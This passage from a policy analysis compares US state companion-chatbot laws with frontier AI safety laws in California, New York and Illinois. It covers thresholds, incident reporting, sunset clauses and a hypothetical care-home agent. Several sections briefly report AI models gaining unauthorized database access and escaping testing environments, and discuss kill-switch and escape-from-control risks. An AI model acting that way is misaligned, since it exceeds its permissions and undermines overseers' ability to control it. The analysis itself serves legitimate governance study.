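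The KIDS Act's compromise, a national minimum that states may exceed, would preserve experiments with stricter rules but lose most of the savings. It would also prevent states from learning that a weaker rule works better. If a trial found that federally required reminders distress isolated teenagers, a state couldn't drop them. California has already replaced its three-hour reminder for minors with one given "periodically". If Congress keeps the three-hour break from the March bill, a court may have to decide whether California's newer rule is too weak.

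## What the chatbot laws imply for governing more capable AI

Congress has also left the states to write the first binding rules for the most capable AI models. These general models can write software, find security flaws and work for hours without supervision, so one failure could hurt many people. States copied chatbot provisions before anyone knew whether they worked. Doing the same with more capable systems could do more harm, but regulating them may differ too much from regulating chatbots for the chatbot laws to be a good guide.

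### The argument in four steps

The argument from chatbots to more capable AI runs as follows:

1. Companion chatbot laws spread fast because the harms were visible, the victims identifiable, the duties simple and both parties willing.
2. Rules for more capable systems lack some of those conditions.
3. States will make those rules by much the same process.
4. The rules may therefore spread slowly, come late or be weak.

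The first step makes a causal claim that twelve states can't establish, because the conditions arrived together, along with two statutes to copy, lobbyists offering wording and a federal order with a promise to spare child safety laws. Visible harm was not enough in Illinois, where the Companion AI Protection Act failed in 2026, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). That bill would have required two audits a year, so its failure at least fits the idea that simple duties help bills pass.

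The chatbot laws can be roughly compared with laws on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and with laws on the largest "frontier" models.

| | Companion chatbots | Decisions about people | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Deaths of named teenagers | Discrimination that applicants may never notice | Security incidents, few known victims |
| Main duties | Notices and crisis referrals | Duty of care, risk assessments | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
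| Political support | Both parties | Failures in states of both parties | Wide margins, but only in Democratic states |
| Result by December 2026 | Twelve states | Colorado's law, replaced before it applied | Three states |

### Colorado's AI Act and its imitators

Colorado passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. According to *Technology Federalism* (Kohler 2025), the act set a duty of care for both the developers of "high risk" systems and the businesses that use them, meaning they must take reasonable precautions to protect people from discrimination. It covered systems that materially affect access to work, housing, education, loans and similar goods.

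Legislators in other states tried to pass bills based on the model and failed. Virginia's HB 2094 would have required assessments of a system's impact and steps against bias, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it as "burdensome". Miller (2025) reports in *US states narrowing AI regulatory efforts with chatbots in crosshairs* that a similar bill failed in Connecticut, and Steptoe reports that New York's bill on high-risk systems failed too. Democrats control the legislatures of Connecticut and New York, so party differences can't fully explain the failures.

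These failures helped turn legislators toward chatbots. In October 2025, Michelle Maldonado, the delegate behind Virginia's bill, told Miller that she would next work on transparency rules for chatbots. That was two months before President Trump's executive order, which is another reason not to give the order too much credit for the chatbot laws. Connecticut also moved to narrower duties. Since 1 October 2026, its CART Act has required employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

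Colorado then repealed and replaced its AI Act on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. It is narrower and relies mainly on notice and explanation. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that it covers technology whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. For example, a landlord that relies on software to score applicants must disclose that it uses such software. Rejected applicants can learn what part the score played and how to correct false data.

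PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the state's revision of its AI law as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That describes the new text fairly, but Colorado had no results of its own to draw on because the 2024 act never took effect. Nobody knows whether the act's duty of care would have reduced discrimination, so other states could learn from Colorado only that such a law is difficult to pass and even more difficult to keep.

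### Common text for the largest models

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have imposed a duty of care on developers and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked experts for advice. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

The state Senate passed the much lighter SB 53 by 37 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. Industry lobbying had weakened this bill too, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

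New York's legislature had passed its own frontier bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December, and New York then overhauled it to resemble SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes it as modelled on the other two. The law firm DWT sets out the shared definitions in DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026):

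- A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
- A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.
- A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model escaping human control.

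Like the three-hour reminder, such specific figures are very unlikely to match by chance, but some come from outside California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the think tank CSIS, traces the computing threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order. The comparison also includes a proposal that the AI company Anthropic published to inform legislators. The states therefore had a shared federal source and a company's draft framework as well as each other's bills.

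CSIS found that the heaviest proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. For example, New York's first version required outside evaluation but the signed text didn't, and California's legislators added the requirement in July 2025 and later removed it. Illinois then adopted it, with yearly independent audits from 2028. This reinvention repairs a gap visible in the earlier texts. California's SB 53 had applied for only about six months when Illinois acted, so there was little experience to draw on.

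No fourth state seems to have followed by December 2026. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending when CSIS finished its comparison in June. Steptoe lists a narrower Virginia measure that involves the state's technology commission and concerns independent organizations that verify AI systems.

The frontier laws at first spread about as fast as the companion laws, reaching three states in a little over nine months, compared with about ten. The companion laws then reached nine more states in four months, while the frontier laws have stayed at three. Most legislatures had ended their sessions by July, so the 2027 sessions will be a fairer test of whether frontier laws spread more slowly.

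### Whether the conditions are really missing

The second step of the argument looks weaker than it did in 2025, because some harms from capable models are now visible. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments. These incidents persuaded a governor who was already interested in the subject, but they may have less effect on a legislator in Boise who has never met anyone they harmed, since database breaches don't leave families who can testify at hearings.

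Simplicity is harder to judge. Publishing a plan and following it is a simple duty only because the law leaves the difficult part to the company. A chatbot operator can use a timer to show a reminder, but there is no settled test for whether a model might escape control. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says that the main requirements in one frontier proposal, including audits and severe-risk evaluations, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". States can therefore keep a frontier law simple by requiring disclosure, or pass a more demanding law and wait for the necessary methods to be developed.

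AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the first choice, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is a reasonable defence of SB 53 as a first step, and it also supports the prediction that the first rules will be weak.

Frontier AI laws may also have more bipartisan support than the argument assumes. SB 53 had no opposing vote in the Senate, and the Illinois bill had broad support in the legislature, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, even the Trump administration briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June made cooperation voluntary, as CSIS recounts. No Republican-led state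 has a frontier law, whereas at least one had passed a chatbot law by the spring of 2026.

The best objection is to the argument's third step. A chatbot operator can show hourly reminders in Washington and none in Texas, but a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. DWT argues that the three frontier laws have already become a national standard in practice. If so, what the first large states put in a rule matters much more than how many states adopt it. The chatbot record would then give little reason to worry that laws will spread slowly and more reason to worry that they will be weakly written. Whether the rules are late depends on the harm. The three laws came before any catastrophe of the size they describe, but any power to order a shutdown will come after dozens of escapes.

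### Which features carry over

| Feature | Chatbot laws | Frontier laws | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition by capability | California asks what the chatbot is able to do | Computing power and revenue | Poorly so far |
| Incident reports | Yearly counts of crisis referrals | In Illinois, within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Well, but numbers are small |
| Published protocols | Crisis protocol | Safety plan | Well, but hard to verify |
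| Private suits | California, Oregon and Washington | None | Not at all |

A capability-based definition would suit frontier models because the danger comes from what a model can do, but someone would have to test a model before knowing whether the law applied. A computing threshold avoids that problem because a developer knows roughly how much computing it has used. Critics of the threshold in SB 1047 objected that if nobody could update it, it might end up covering routine models while missing small, efficient ones with dangerous abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

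Incident reports on frontier models are due within days, so officials may be able to act on them. But serious incidents are rare. If developers report ten in one year and seven in the next, chance alone could easily explain the drop, whereas a similar percentage drop in thousands of crisis referrals would be worth investigating. States may learn more from detailed accounts of near misses than from totals.

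In both fields, a company can publish a good protocol and follow it badly. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on whistleblowers, the press and the attorney general's suspicions.

Private lawsuits are the feature of chatbot laws that legislators have most clearly left out of bills on more capable AI. The Carnegie Endowment notes that state bills moved from liability toward transparency after the SB 1047 veto. This makes some sense, because few people can show that a missing safety plan injured them, and even a rich company might be unable to compensate everyone after a disaster that killed thousands. But ordinary negligence law still applies, and Kohler points out that it gives developers a financial reason to prevent foreseeable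 harm. The public has also learned far more about chatbots from the Setzer and Raine suits, which began under older law, than from any required report.

### An agent that works for days

Systems that fall between companion chatbots and models capable of catastrophic harm are a harder case. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to find a care home for her mother. Over six days it compares homes, writes to their staff, fills in forms and pays a deposit. It remembers what she has told it, and every evening it reports its progress and asks how she is coping.

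The companion laws were written for conversation, and their three kinds of definition lead to different results for the agent. California's probably covers it, because the agent can sustain a relationship and she doesn't use it only for productivity. New York's arguably covers it because of the evening question, though the company could respond that it didn't design the agent to simulate a relationship. Nebraska's probably doesn't cover it, since the agent mainly carries out tasks.

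The frontier laws depend on the model underneath. A common estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above it. The two versions of the agent might behave identically while she uses them. Even above the threshold, the duties fall on the model's developer, so a start-up that builds the agent on another company's model has none under these laws.

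Suppose the agent pays $9,000 to a fake care home and sends it the medical records of the user's mother. A crisis protocol would help if the user wrote that she couldn't go on, but it does nothing about the payment. A three-hour reminder doesn't help if she is asleep while the agent works overnight. Maine's disclosure law protects consumers from businesses' chatbots, but this agent works for the consumer.

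The loss is also far too small to fall under the frontier laws. Even if stolen deposits count as property damage, about 111,000 people would have to lose $9,000 each in a single incident to reach the $1 billion threshold, and the incident would have to be one of the kinds the laws list. She could still sue for negligence or breach of contract, or complain to the attorney general.

A definition based on a system's authority to act might cover this gap better than either existing type. A law using it could apply to systems that spend money, sign agreements or share private records for someone, and could require spending limits, a log of actions and confirmation before steps that are hard to undo. This template would also be untested, but its duties are nearly as simple as a reminder, and the harms would have identifiable victims.

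### Whether an early template settles the field

Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait. SB 53 is an attempt to resolve this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. But Ziosi and colleagues also warn that California's first choices, such as which companies to cover and how detailed their plans must be, will shape its approach for years.

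An early template can last for reasons unrelated to its quality. Companies build their compliance systems around it, and legislators elsewhere adopt it to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Congress may then turn it into a national rule. CSIS suggests that the state frontier laws could become the model for a federal law that overrides them. By June 2026, the three-hour reminder had gone through the first part of this process.

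People usually defend a weak first law by saying that legislators can amend it, and that strengthening a weak law is easier than starting with none. California's experience supports this view. The state rewrote much of SB 243 within a year, and it may soon do the same with SB 53. In June 2026 CSIS concluded that a shutdown requirement had lost support. Three months later Newsom revived the idea, along with other parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His order only asked experts to consider a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

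The recommendations that followed on 18 November went further. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training and deployment, and have the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In early December, Newsom was planning another order so that agencies could start preparing before the laws pass, according to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026).

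These proposals would be the closest thing to policy learning in the record, because they respond to what happened while SB 53 was in force. But it is unclear whether officials learned about the escapes from reports under that law or from the news. The proposals were also still only recommendations in early December.

Amendments can also weaken a law. Colorado narrowed its act before it applied, and New York gave up parts of its original design to match California. Strengthening a law usually takes a new shock. For chatbots, that was a series of deaths that became public over two years. Frontier models have so far caused only incidents short of catastrophe, but lawmakers can't count on that continuing. The reply is therefore convincing for a state with an active legislature and frequent warnings. It is much less convincing for states that copied the text and haven't returned to it, or for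 Congress, which rarely revisits a law within a year.

### Ways to improve learning

#### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless legislators renew it. Utah narrowed its disclosure law when part of it was about to expire. Colorado's new AI law uses a sunset clause more narrowly. It gives companies 60 days to correct most violations, but only until 2030, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026).

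An expiry date forces a decision on whether to keep a rule, but it also makes a good rule easy to end, since opponents only have to block its renewal. A review clause is safer because the law stays in force during the review. The date matters in either case, because a review of California's companion law in early 2027 would come before any operators' reports, while one in 2028 could use the first set.

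#### Agency rulemaking

If an agency can change a threshold, the legislature doesn't have to pass a bill each time the technology changes. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update key definitions. The final law has the Department of Technology send recommendations to the legislature instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. This keeps elected officials responsible, but an outdated threshold can stay in law because legislators are too busy to change it.

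Colorado chose rulemaking, and its attorney general is writing the rules for chatbots and automated decisions in one proceeding. His office revised its August draft in October after businesses commented. Crenshaw welcomed some of the changes but argued that several provisions still went beyond the statute and that the office had published no estimate of their cost. The second complaint is fair, because a state that wants evidence of benefits should also want evidence of costs. Rulemaking at least makes officials put such arguments on the record.

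#### Shared incident data and outside checks

Developers of frontier models will report to a different agency in each of the three states. If those agencies pooled their reports, they could notice when a company told Illinois something it had left out in California. Pooling wouldn't triple the number of incidents they see, because the same few companies report to all three. It would add more for chatbots, since states will collect different figures about different users. Agencies would have to keep some of the shared information confidential, because companies will worry about trade secrets and a detailed account of a security failure can help an attacker.

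Reports are more credible if outsiders check them. California's SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up independent organizations to assess AI systems, but according to Sen. McNerney's office, using them is voluntary. Illinois makes audits compulsory a year later. Comparing the two states could show whether compulsory audits find more than voluntary ones, if auditors have reliable methods by then.

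Utah's "Learning Laboratory", which Kohler describes, offers a different source of evidence. It temporarily relaxes some rules so that companies can test AI products under an agreement with the state. This could work well for the care-home agent. It is less suitable for catastrophic risks, because a failed trial could cause the catastrophe, and because companies that volunteer are probably more careful than those that don't.

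#### Lawmakers' working groups

In 2023, state legislators organized their own forum, the Multistate AI Working Group, and more than 200 lawmakers from 48 states took part. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy now hosts it as the State AI Policy Forum, according to Miller. A group like this costs little and reaches legislators whose staff have no time to follow other states. It could keep up with frontier bills because there are only a handful each session, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

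A forum could spread bill text more efficiently than evidence, because members who meet before a session tend to bring drafts, and a draft from a respected colleague is easy to copy. The university host could help by collecting operators' reports, court rulings and repealed provisions as well as new bills.
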